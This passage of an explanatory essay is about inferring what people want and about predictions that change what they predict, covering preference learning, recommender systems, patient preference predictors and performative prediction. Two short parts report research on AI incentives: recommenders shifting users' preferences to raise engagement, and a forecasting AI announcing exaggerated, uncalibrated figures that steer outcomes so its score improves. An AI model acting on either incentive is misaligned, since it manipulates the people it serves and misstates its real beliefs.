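| Utility of staying minus utility of going home | β | Chance that she stays | What this says about Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She mildly prefers to stay and usually does |
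| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | She strongly prefers to stay but acts on this erratically |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers to go home but tends to do the opposite |

If her employer locked the office at five on Fridays, Ruth would lose a little in the first case, lose a great deal in the second, and be better off in the third. A system could predict what she does on Fridays as well as anyone could without showing which case is true.

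Watching Ruth make other choices does not help us separate her utilities from β. If we multiply all her utilities by 10 and divide β by 10, the model predicts the same behaviour in every choice she faces. The same is true if we reverse the sign of both.

We can make progress only by adding assumptions. Suppose Ruth also picks a 20-euro voucher over a 10-euro voucher 73% of the time. If she wants more money rather than less, β must be positive. If β is also the same for vouchers and Fridays, staying late is worth as much to her as the larger voucher's extra 10 euros. Both assumptions go beyond the data, and the assumption that β is the same is doubtful, because someone who cannot bring herself to leave her desk may have no trouble taking the larger voucher.

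### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

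"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" considers an observer who already knows a person's policy π completely and can predict what the person will do in every situation. Any reward function R is still compatible with the behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores R and simply produces π. An AI system that tried to serve the person on this evidence could do great harm. Whatever it did, the loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some compatible reward function.

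Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of what she does. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

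- Ruth wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- At every moment Ruth wants to do precisely what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
- At every moment Ruth wants to avoid precisely what she is doing, and she always fails.

Each absurd explanation adds only a line or two to the description of Ruth's behaviour. A sensible explanation would be that she values her father's company and interesting work, and that she puts off hard decisions. It would also have to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such details, so it would probably be longer than the absurd explanations.

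The "probably" is needed because Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible account of Ruth in a single symbol, but only if they already knew that account. Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of Ruth's values in the sensible account and have the planner reverse them back, we get an explanation of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite of what she wants in the sensible account. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer either explanation.

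People infer one another's wants all the time. When a man goes red in the face, shouts and starts throwing punches, everyone present concludes that he is angry and wants to hurt someone. The man himself will often confirm this later, and the inference helps observers predict what he will do next.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept all this. They explain it by saying that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and say people could not have learned them from behaviour alone. It is still true, then, that behaviour shows what people want only to someone who brings such assumptions to it. This hardly matters in the angry man's case, because the assumptions are as secure as anything we believe about people.

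It matters more where assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some participants in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument. A language model has presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, so it may infer what Ruth wants about as well as an acquaintance would. But agreement between the model and the acquaintance is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may rely on the same mistaken assumption.

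The theorem still applies if we ask Ruth, because her answer is also behaviour. To treat "I want to go" as evidence that she wants to go, we have to assume that people mostly know what they want and say so honestly. This is usually a very good assumption, and it is part of why a person's own word about what they want has special standing.

### Clicks and what people say they want

Companies that run recommender systems assume instead that people click on what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who refills the bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

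In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. While the thoughtful self is interested, each item in the feed is worth v on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the user would like to leave, but with probability p the impulsive self goes on to the next item anyway. The expected length of a visit is

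1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and its expected value to the thoughtful self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user is glad to see, and the second covers the items she can't resist. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Average visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 items | 18 |
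| Harder to resist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 6 |
| Harder still to resist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |

If a company replaced the original feed with either of the next two, visits would grow from five items to nine. One replacement would make users much better off and the other would make them worse off, but the company couldn't tell which from the length of visits. If the company can change only p, visits are longest just before users give up on the site altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that visits at this point are worth nothing to users.

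The company in this model is trying to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the problem. In the model, return visits are better evidence than the length of a visit, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit at all. A user who keeps coming back therefore expects to get something out of it.

This argument is about what could happen, and it depends on a normative assumption of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who thought that Ruth really enjoys her evenings of videos, and feels guilty only because her parents disapproved of television, would interpret the same table differently.

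Twitter, now called X, provides evidence that what people click on differs from what they say they want. Its algorithm chose posts by predicting how users would engage with them, for example whether they would reply, repost or linger for two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order. By the standard of revealed preference, users therefore wanted this ranking.

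In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users what kinds of posts they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter regularly. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them from view, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers had registered their questions and analysis in advance.

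| Posts the algorithm chose, compared with the most recent posts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| How much users wanted to see them, all posts | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted to see them, political posts | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |

A standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary, so the two differences in what users wanted are small. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so predicted engagement was of some use as a guide to what they would say they wanted. But it was misleading on politics, where the algorithm chose much angrier posts and users said they wanted these less than the political posts they would have seen without it.

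Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 posts by what each person said they wanted, and picked the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because people had rejected posts from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's choices.

Probably not everyone would endorse such a feed on reflection. Many people think they ought to hear fair criticism of their own side, even if they would rather not read it. The study did not test this, since participants gave only a quick verdict on each post. It also covered only two weeks on an old version of one platform, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, it shows that a company can predict engagement well enough to keep people on its site longer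 while being wrong about which political posts they would ask for.

### Patients who can no longer answer

Unlike Twitter's users, a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia cannot say what they want, but somebody still has to decide about their treatment. Under a standard called substituted judgement, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

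Relatives often mispredict what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them predicted their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 answers. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen who should decide, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

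These results encouraged the idea that a statistical model might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, then using patterns in their answers to estimate what a particular patient would want.

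*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added facts about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

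The comparison with partners is fair because it concerns the same people and the same question. But the best model's 70.6% accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of making the same prediction for everyone. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* used data from the Swiss part of the same survey programme and found that 65.2% of older adults wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811 people, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the model would have gained only five or six percentage points by using information about each individual.

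The same Swiss data illustrate the difference between a stated want and a considered desire. Only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want resuscitation. Some of them might have answered differently if they had known the odds. A model could predict everyone's answer perfectly and still lead doctors to resuscitate someone who would have refused if he had known them.

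Researchers could test for this by telling participants the true odds, asking the question again, and scoring the model on the second set of answers. The score would show how accurately the model predicts a limited kind of considered desire, namely what people say once they have learned one important fact.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 each patient's choices from 28 pairs of treatments, which differed in survival, health side effects and cost, and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so the result shows that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern in a set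 of choices, but not how well it would predict a real person's choices.

A prediction about a patient who has already lost the ability to decide cannot be tested directly. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the patient cannot confirm the answer now and may never recover. A patient who does recover may want something different from before, perhaps because of the illness itself. Testers therefore have to use a stand-in, which is how people who can still make decisions answer questions about imaginary situations. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions are just as hard to check, so it is sensible to compare all the methods on the same stand-in.

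Checking predictions against what people say they would want is a sound way to choose between methods, but what people say may differ from what they want when the decision arises. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. A model that correctly predicted what a healthy man of 60 would say might be wrong about what he would want at 75.

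Critics have objected that predicting a patient's wishes from demographic facts fails to respect the patient as an individual, even if the prediction is accurate. Earp and colleagues propose a more personal predictor, a language model trained on what the patient has written, such as emails and messages. Marchegiani (2026) argues against this proposal in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages include a clear statement about the treatment in question, the family should read that statement and check when it was written and whether it was a joke. If there is no such statement, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and write in the patient's style, which may convince the family that the prediction reflects the patient's views. Marchegiani instead proposes software that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word.

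The first half of the dilemma is convincing where a patient has said something definite. But most evidence is less direct. A woman may have written about her faith, her fear of depending on others and her hope of seeing a grandchild grow up, and someone has to judge what these imply about the treatment she would want. Marchegiani would leave this judgment to the family and the doctors. But families who had talked to the patient about treatment predicted no better than those who had not, so it is unclear whether they would use the retrieved statements well.

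The second half is a stronger objection to how the software presents its answer than to the answer itself. If predictions from population patterns have a good track record, a family has reason to believe them, even though they draw on nothing the patient wrote. Whether acting on them respects the patient is a separate question. Starke and Jox were among the critics who said it does not, arguing that respect requires understanding the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues note that both researchers later helped to develop the Swiss predictor.

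Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found none of these systems in clinical use 18 years after they were first proposed. They blame the design, which produces a few general preferences and ignores how decisions unfold. After a severe brain injury, for example, doctors and relatives make decisions under time pressure, and a general prediction that the patient "would want resuscitation" is of limited help.

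### What people would want if they knew more

Some people who worry about very powerful AI have proposed that it should act on people's considered desires rather than on their clicks or instructions. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on the wishes they turned out to share.

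In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, a man wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and wished him well would give him box B. There is a clear fact about what he would want if he knew more, because the missing information would change his choice of box but not his desire for the diamond.

Ruth's case is harder because reflection may change what she cares about. If she talks to her father before spending a week in Oslo, she may feel all week that she is about to abandon him, and decide to stay at home. If she goes to Oslo first, she may come back excited, hear his worries as an attempt to hold on to her, and decide to leave. She would have learned the same facts and thought about them equally carefully in both cases, but reached opposite conclusions.

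Critics of extrapolated volition have objected for years that the arguments a person ends up accepting may depend on the order in which she heard them, or on her mood that day. Long reflection could magnify these chance effects. If so, there may be no single answer to what Ruth would want on reflection.

An 80% probability that Ruth has a considered desire to live in Oslo could then mean two things. It could mean that every reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to the same conclusion, and the system gives an 80% chance that the conclusion is yes. Or it could mean that 80% of the reasonable ways lead to yes and the rest lead to no. In the first case, there is a single fact about what she would want, and the system might have got it wrong. In the second, there is no such fact, so premise 3 of the argument for adopting the system's figure fails unless the friend accepts a fact about the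 proportion instead.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by having the AI act only where the results agree. Defenders can point out that some desires are very stable. For example, hardly any amount of reflection would make Ruth wish to lose her savings for nothing. Sceptics doubt that agreement extends much further than that, especially across all of humanity. Some defenders answer that it doesn't have to, because there may be many possible futures that nearly everyone would be delighted with, and an AI could choose any of them. This is a reasonable answer about what an AI should do, but it is less useful for predicting which of two cities Ruth would prefer.

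Later versions of the idea are meant to be more definite. One suggestion is to simulate a thousand copies of a thoughtful person, let them live comfortably and debate for as long as they like, and carry out whatever plan a large majority supports. This procedure would give a definite result, although a slightly different procedure might have given a different one. Armstrong has suggested starting from the partial preferences people already have, such as comparisons they make in their thoughts, and combining them by explicit rules. These rules would be normative assumptions of the kind he and Mindermann had said were necessary, and because they would be explicit, others could dispute them.

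The friend could skip the procedure and ask a chatbot what Ruth would want if she had thought about it carefully for a year. A model trained to continue text will produce the kind of answer that usually follows such a request. Its training texts include people's guesses about what they would want, advice columns and a lot of fiction, but few, if any, examples of someone's wishes before and after the kind of reflection Yudkowsky had in mind. Further training on human ratings does not supply these examples, because the raters do not know what Ruth would conclude either. The answer may be wise, and the friend may find it helpful to think about, but no record of past successes supports it.

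He can get a checkable prediction by asking something narrower, such as what Ruth will say after a week in Oslo in January and then a long talk with her father. Testers could score these predictions for many people with similar offers. If Ruth does both before she has to answer the firm, she will learn the answer herself.

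## Predictions that reach the person they are about

If the friend mentions the 80% to Ruth before she has answered the firm, it may affect what she does. A prediction is self-defeating if announcing it helps to make it false, as when drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic take another road. It is self-fulfilling if announcing it helps to make it true, as when savers who hear that their bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. Premise 4 of the argument for adopting a system's figure fails in both cases, because announcing the prediction changes the fact it is about.

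### Announcements that come true

Suppose a pollster announces that a share p of a town's residents will vote. If the residents like to join in, turnout might be 0.3 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.4 would then produce a turnout of 0.5, and announcing 0.8 would produce 0.7. The only announcement that would come true is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the residents instead tend to stay at home when they expect everyone else to vote, turnout might be 0.9 − 0.8p, and only an announcement of 0.5 would come true.

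Suppose turnout would be 1 − p whenever a pollster announced a forecast of p. Before announcing anything, the pollster could solve p = 1 − p and find that a forecast of 0.5 would stay correct after people reacted to it. Some social scientists doubted that a forecaster could find such a figure, because people would react to each revised forecast and make another revision necessary. Revising the forecast after each vote would indeed fail in this example, since announcing 0.3 would produce a turnout of 0.7, and then announcing 0.7 would produce a turnout of 0.3.

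In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly general conditions there is a forecast that will still be correct after people react to its announcement. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their result. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces p. If the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump, then R(p) = p for at least one p.

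Let R(p) be the turnout that results from announcing p, with both expressed as shares between 0 and 1. Since turnout can't be below 0 or above 1, R(p) − p is zero or positive when p is 0, and zero or negative when p is 1. If R is continuous, R(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and announcing that p produces a turnout of exactly p. Grunberg and Modigliani later complained in *Reflexive Prediction* that the philosopher Roger Buck had started from the endless regress and misunderstood their theorem.

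The theorem shows that a correct announcement exists, but a forecaster has to know R to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If residents of the first town reacted only half as strongly as the pollster assumed, turnout would be 0.3 + 0.25p. Announcing 0.6 would produce a turnout of 0.45, and the correct announcement would be 0.4. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

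Palacio-Vera's own model replaces R with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like savers in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a public prediction can come true even when nobody could have predicted the outcome in private, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

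### Reactions that jump

Continuity is a reasonable assumption about the turnout of a large town, where each person adds very little to the total, but it is less safe for one person. Suppose Ruth always does the opposite of what anyone announces. Then the friend can't correctly announce either that she will accept or that she will refuse. Announcing a probability helps only if her reaction changes gradually. If her chance of accepting is 1 − p when he announces p, he can correctly say 50%. But if she accepts whenever the figure is 50% or lower and refuses whenever it is higher, no figure is right. The friend can still predict what she will do if he keeps the prediction to himself. For example, if he says "yes" aloud, he can be sure that she will refuse.

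Few people are so contrary, but institutions often create similar jumps by acting on a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, and one student's chance is 70% with help and 50% without. No prediction about her can be correct. If the system predicts a figure below 60%, she gets help and her chance is 70%. If it predicts 60% or more, she gets no help and her chance is 50%.

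*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a system can still be calibrated in such cases if it chooses its predictions partly at random. Suppose the system gives half of the students like this one a 59.9% chance of graduating and the other half 60%. The first half get help and 70% of them graduate, while 50% of the second half graduate. Rounded to whole percentages, every prediction is 60%, and 60% of the students graduated. The predictions therefore look perfectly calibrated, even though each was about 10 points off for the student who received it.

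### Records that come from influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The definition covers predictions that affect people through someone else's decision as well as predictions that people hear about themselves.

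In the usual theory of prediction, a model tries to minimise its average error on a fixed population of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that result from using it, and ℓ for the penalty on a single case Z, the average penalty is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal model makes this quantity as small as possible. A model is stable if no other model would have had a lower average penalty on the cases that the stable model produced.

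An example from their paper, with engineers in place of coins, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of Norwegian-speaking engineers would accept a job in Oslo if they heard a prediction of 50%, and each additional 4 points in the announced prediction raises the share who accept by 1 point.

| Announced chance | Share who then accept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
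| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

A firm that announced 70%, observed 75% and updated its model would announce 75% next time and observe 76.25%. With repeated updates, the forecast would settle at about 76.7%, where it is calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining settles under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes to the model have only limited effects on people. If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle.

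Announcing 90% gives the best score even though only 80% of the engineers then accept, so the optimal figure is not calibrated. The higher figure persuades more engineers to accept, and an event with a chance of 80% is easier to predict than one with a chance of 76.7%. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty only when the stated figure does not affect the outcome. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies this problem for an AI that tries to maximise its forecasting score while its predictions influence the world. One way to remove the incentive to exaggerate is to train the system as if its predictions had no effect on the outcomes.

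Perdomo's later paper gives a more extreme example. Suppose an event's chance is always 1 percentage point higher than the announced figure if that figure is 50% or less, and 1 point lower otherwise. A system that switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score will be about 0.25, the worst possible for any constant announcement. A system that always announces 0% will score 0.01. Neither system needs any information about the people concerned, because the event's chance is always within 1 point of whatever it announces.

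A system's predictions may be accurate after deployment because they influenced what people did, not because the system could foresee it. Suppose a system picks half of a firm's engineers at random and predicts that each has an 80% chance of accepting a job abroad, then predicts a 40% chance for each of the others. Managers offer moving costs and a flat to the engineers with the higher figure. If 80% of those engineers accept and 40% of the others do, the system will look calibrated and seem to distinguish keen engineers from reluctant ones, even though it had no information about any of them.

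The firm could detect this by choosing a random sample of engineers and hiding their figures from them and from everyone who deals with them. If half of the sample accept regardless of what the system predicted, its success came from the managers. But the friend needs a different test if he means to tell Ruth the figure, because a record of hidden predictions shows only how well the system predicts people who have not heard their figures.

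### Recommenders and changing tastes

A recommender system's predictions nearly always reach the people they are about, because the system uses them to choose what to show. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating a person gives. Participants saw the rating a system supposedly expected them to give a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it. The researchers had set some of the predictions artificially high or low. People who had seen a high prediction rated the programme higher than people who had seen a low one, and the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was.

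A company that scored its predictions against such ratings would overestimate how well it understood its users, because showing them the predictions would cause part of the agreement. The experiments measured opinions immediately after viewing, so they do not show that a recommender can permanently change anyone's tastes.

Lasting changes would matter more. Suppose a man chooses jazz half the time and folk the other half. A system that always predicts jazz will be right 50% of the time. If it plays him mostly jazz for a year and he comes to choose it 90% of the time, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that systems trained to increase long-term engagement have an incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They demonstrated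 the effect with simulated users, which shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

It can be hard to tell whether a recommender changed someone or detected something that was already true of them. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* describes a woman whose Netflix recommendations seemed to reflect her bisexuality before she was aware of it. Spotify also recommended her a "sapphic" playlist. The article holds that the videos did not make her bisexual, which is surely right. But people who got the same recommendations and were not bisexual have no similar experience to report, so her case does not show how often such recommendations are accurate.

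### Asking an algorithm what one wants

Someone who hears a prediction about herself also has to decide whether to believe it. Casey Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) begins with the thought that something is out of place when people leave an inquiry into their own minds to an AI. Doyle compares this unease with that about algorithms in criminal law. In both settings, people feel entitled to count as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence.

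A familiar puzzle about statistical evidence illustrates the feeling. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a cinema got in without paying, and a court knows nothing about one man except that he was there. The chance that he did not pay is 95%, but most people think the court should not convict him on this evidence, because the court has not looked at what he did. Ruth may feel much the same if she receives a system's prediction that she wants to leave home, based on the fact that 80% of people with her record do. She expects her own answer to count, even if the figure is accurate for people like her.

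Doyle thinks the best explanation is agentialism, a view about how people know their own minds. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defines it as the claim that, in central cases, this knowledge rests on an entitlement that comes from a person's ability to shape attitudes in response to reasons. The entitlement does not reduce to evidence or reliability. McGeer compares this self-knowledge to a maker's knowledge of what she makes. A person asked whether she believes there will be a third world war normally thinks about world politics, not her own past behaviour. Ruth can likewise answer the question "Do you want this job?" by thinking about the work, the city and her father, and her answer partly settles what she wants.

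If agentialists are right, a system that infers Ruth's wish from her record misses how such wishes come about. Its answer may still be correct, but if she simply accepts it, she skips the thinking that would normally give her the wish or change it. *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind* (2019) adds that knowing one's own attitude in the first-person way includes finding it intelligible from one's own point of view. Ruth could correctly believe, because a system told her, that she wants to live in Oslo and still see nothing attractive about living there.

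Opponents of agentialism, called empiricists, hold that people know their own attitudes through evidence or some other reliable process, such as introspection. Gertler, who defends empiricism, reconstructs the argument against it from the work of the philosopher Tyler Burge. According to this argument, rational people have a duty to fit their beliefs to their evidence, which requires reasoning critically about those beliefs. Burge holds that people can reason this way only if they know their beliefs without relying on observation. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, people must have this kind of knowledge.

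The disputed step is the claim about observation. Burge supports it with the case of a juror who believes that a defendant is guilty, realises that the evidence is weak, and finds that the belief persists. The juror knows of the belief only as an observer would, and has to look for a way to get rid of it. In genuine critical reasoning, seeing that the evidence is weak would remove the belief at once. Gertler replies that the ability to act directly on one's reasons distinguishes genuine reasoning, and that a person can have this ability however she came to know of her belief.

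Gertler's reply is convincing about where self-knowledge comes from, but it doesn't rebut most of the case against relying on the algorithm. Empiricists can agree that Ruth's wishes respond to her reasons. If her wishes do respond to reasons, thinking about Oslo may change what she wants, while accepting a figure computed from her past gives her no reason to want anything.

Other people also have to decide how much weight to give what Ruth says about herself. Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, proposes that we should presume people are right when they say what they currently think or want, and that to reject what they say, we need both evidence that it is false and evidence for an explanation of how they went wrong. If a friend who never drinks coffee says he wants a cup, his past habits are not enough to show that he doesn't. We would also need some reason to think, for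 example, that he was drunk or only trying to fit in. But if he says that someone else is upset about a baseball result, knowing that this person dislikes baseball may be reason enough to doubt him.

On this account, an opaque system seldom justifies overruling someone. If it gives an 80% chance that Ruth wants to live in Oslo and she says she doesn't, the figure is evidence that she is wrong but does not explain why. The friend would need to know more, such as that she hides her wishes when her father is in the room. Barz argues in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* that Doyle has not found a correct and philosophically significant account of this authority. Doyle's requirement may be too strict. If a system had been right in 95 of 100 cases where it contradicted what people said they wanted, it would be odd to ignore it just because it gave no explanation. But compiling such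 a record would require an independent way to find out what those people wanted, which is rarely available.

People may also accept an algorithm's account of them too readily. *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026) describes how ChatGPT summarised a year of the author's conversations, 909 in all, as three themes and a picture of objects from his life. Blashki, a doctor, found the portrait accurate and was troubled that he had accepted it without question. If the summary then led him to spend more time on the themes it named, it would become even more accurate.

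### Deciding after hearing the prediction

A prediction about Ruth's choice raises a harder problem than one about her wishes, because she will make the choice herself. Can she, while still deciding, treat the 80% prediction as evidence about what she will do?

Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, have held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that people cannot coherently assign probabilities to options they are still choosing between. According to one argument, if Ruth's credence that she will accept a job is 0.8, she should be willing to bet on it at the corresponding odds. But she can win the bet by accepting the job, and a large enough bet would give her a reason to. Her willingness to bet would then show what she would do for the money rather than a credence she already had.

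Alan Hájek defends the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The argument about bets seems to show only that betting is a poor way to measure such a credence, just as a thermometer that heats the water is a poor way to measure its temperature. Ruth may also need the credence to make other decisions. If her gym offers a discount for renewing today, she has to consider how likely she is to leave, even though she has not decided.

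She can therefore treat the 80% as evidence of what she will do, but it is not in itself a reason to do it. If she accepted the job merely because of the prediction, she would be ignoring everything that makes the job good or bad. But if a system predicts a consequence of taking the job, such as feeling lonely during her first winter, she should weigh that prediction like any other evidence about the job.

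Once Ruth decides, she also has evidence that the system lacked, so premise 5 fails. Lam (2026) notes in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge* that people have beliefs about their own intentional actions that seem warranted without observation. If Ruth has resolved to sign the contract this afternoon, she can say that she is going to Oslo without first observing her own behaviour. She hardly needs the 80% prediction any more, because very little can stop her from signing.

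Suppose a smoker who has resolved to quit learns that 90% of people like him start again within a year. Evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should follow the evidence, would say he should be 10% confident of succeeding unless he has other evidence. Many of the people in the statistics were also determined to quit, so his determination does not set him apart.

Berislav Marušić disagrees in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that people who resolve to do something difficult may rationally believe they will do it, even when the evidence suggests they may well fail, provided that the action is up to them and they have good reason to do it. On this view, the smoker answers the question of whether he will smoke by deciding not to. If he only predicted what he would do, he would be viewing his future as a spectator and avoiding responsibility for it.

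Marušić's view describes well what making a serious resolution is like, and it explains why "I'll probably fail" sounds odd in a promise. But if 100 smokers with a 10% success rate all followed his advice and became certain they would quit, 90 would be wrong. Their beliefs would have a Brier score of 0.9, compared with 0.09 if each had a credence of 0.1 (lower is better). Believing they will succeed may be admirable or useful, but resolving to quit does not by itself make the belief accurate.

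Defenders of such resolutions can answer that confidence improves the odds. Suppose the smoker's chance of success is 0.05 + 0.2c, where c is his credence that he will succeed. His credence equals his actual chance only when both are 0.0625. If he were certain of success, his chance would be 0.25, four times as high. He would have a good practical reason to be confident, but he would still be wrong to think success was certain.

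He can resolve to stop and still believe the statistics, because a person can firmly intend to do something without being sure of succeeding. His decision may also change which statistics apply to him. Suppose that, of 100 smokers like him, 60 relied on willpower and 58 of them relapsed, while 40 used nicotine patches and 32 of them relapsed. The relapse rate is 90% overall, but about 97% without patches and 80% with them. If the patches caused the difference, he can raise his chance of success from about 3% to 20% by deciding to use them. A doctor who told him only the 90% figure might discourage him from trying, and so help make the prediction come true.

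### How well people predict themselves

There is good evidence that people often misjudge what they will do, which is a reason to give what they say about themselves less weight when predicting their behaviour. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale, and 83% said they would, but only 43% did. The students had expected 56% of their peers to buy one, which was much closer to the truth than their predictions about themselves.

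Self-predictions can be too optimistic on average and still contain useful information. The totals in the daffodil study would be the same if 42 of the 83 students who said they would buy a flower bought one, as did 1 of the 17 who said they wouldn't. Anyone who knew this could read "I will" as about a 50% chance of buying and "I won't" as about 6%, which would be more informative than giving everyone a 43% chance.

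In a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students were more confident than their roommates and parents about how long the students' romantic relationships would last, but the students' predictions tended to be less accurate. However, their ratings of the quality of their relationships were a good guide to which ones would survive, so they had relevant information but didn't use it well in their forecasts.

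In a Dutch competition on predicting births, the best survey model did better than one that used only people's stated plans for children. This suggests that a system should combine what people say about their intentions with other evidence. It does not show that the system understands people better than they understand themselves, because part of its success may depend on what they told it.

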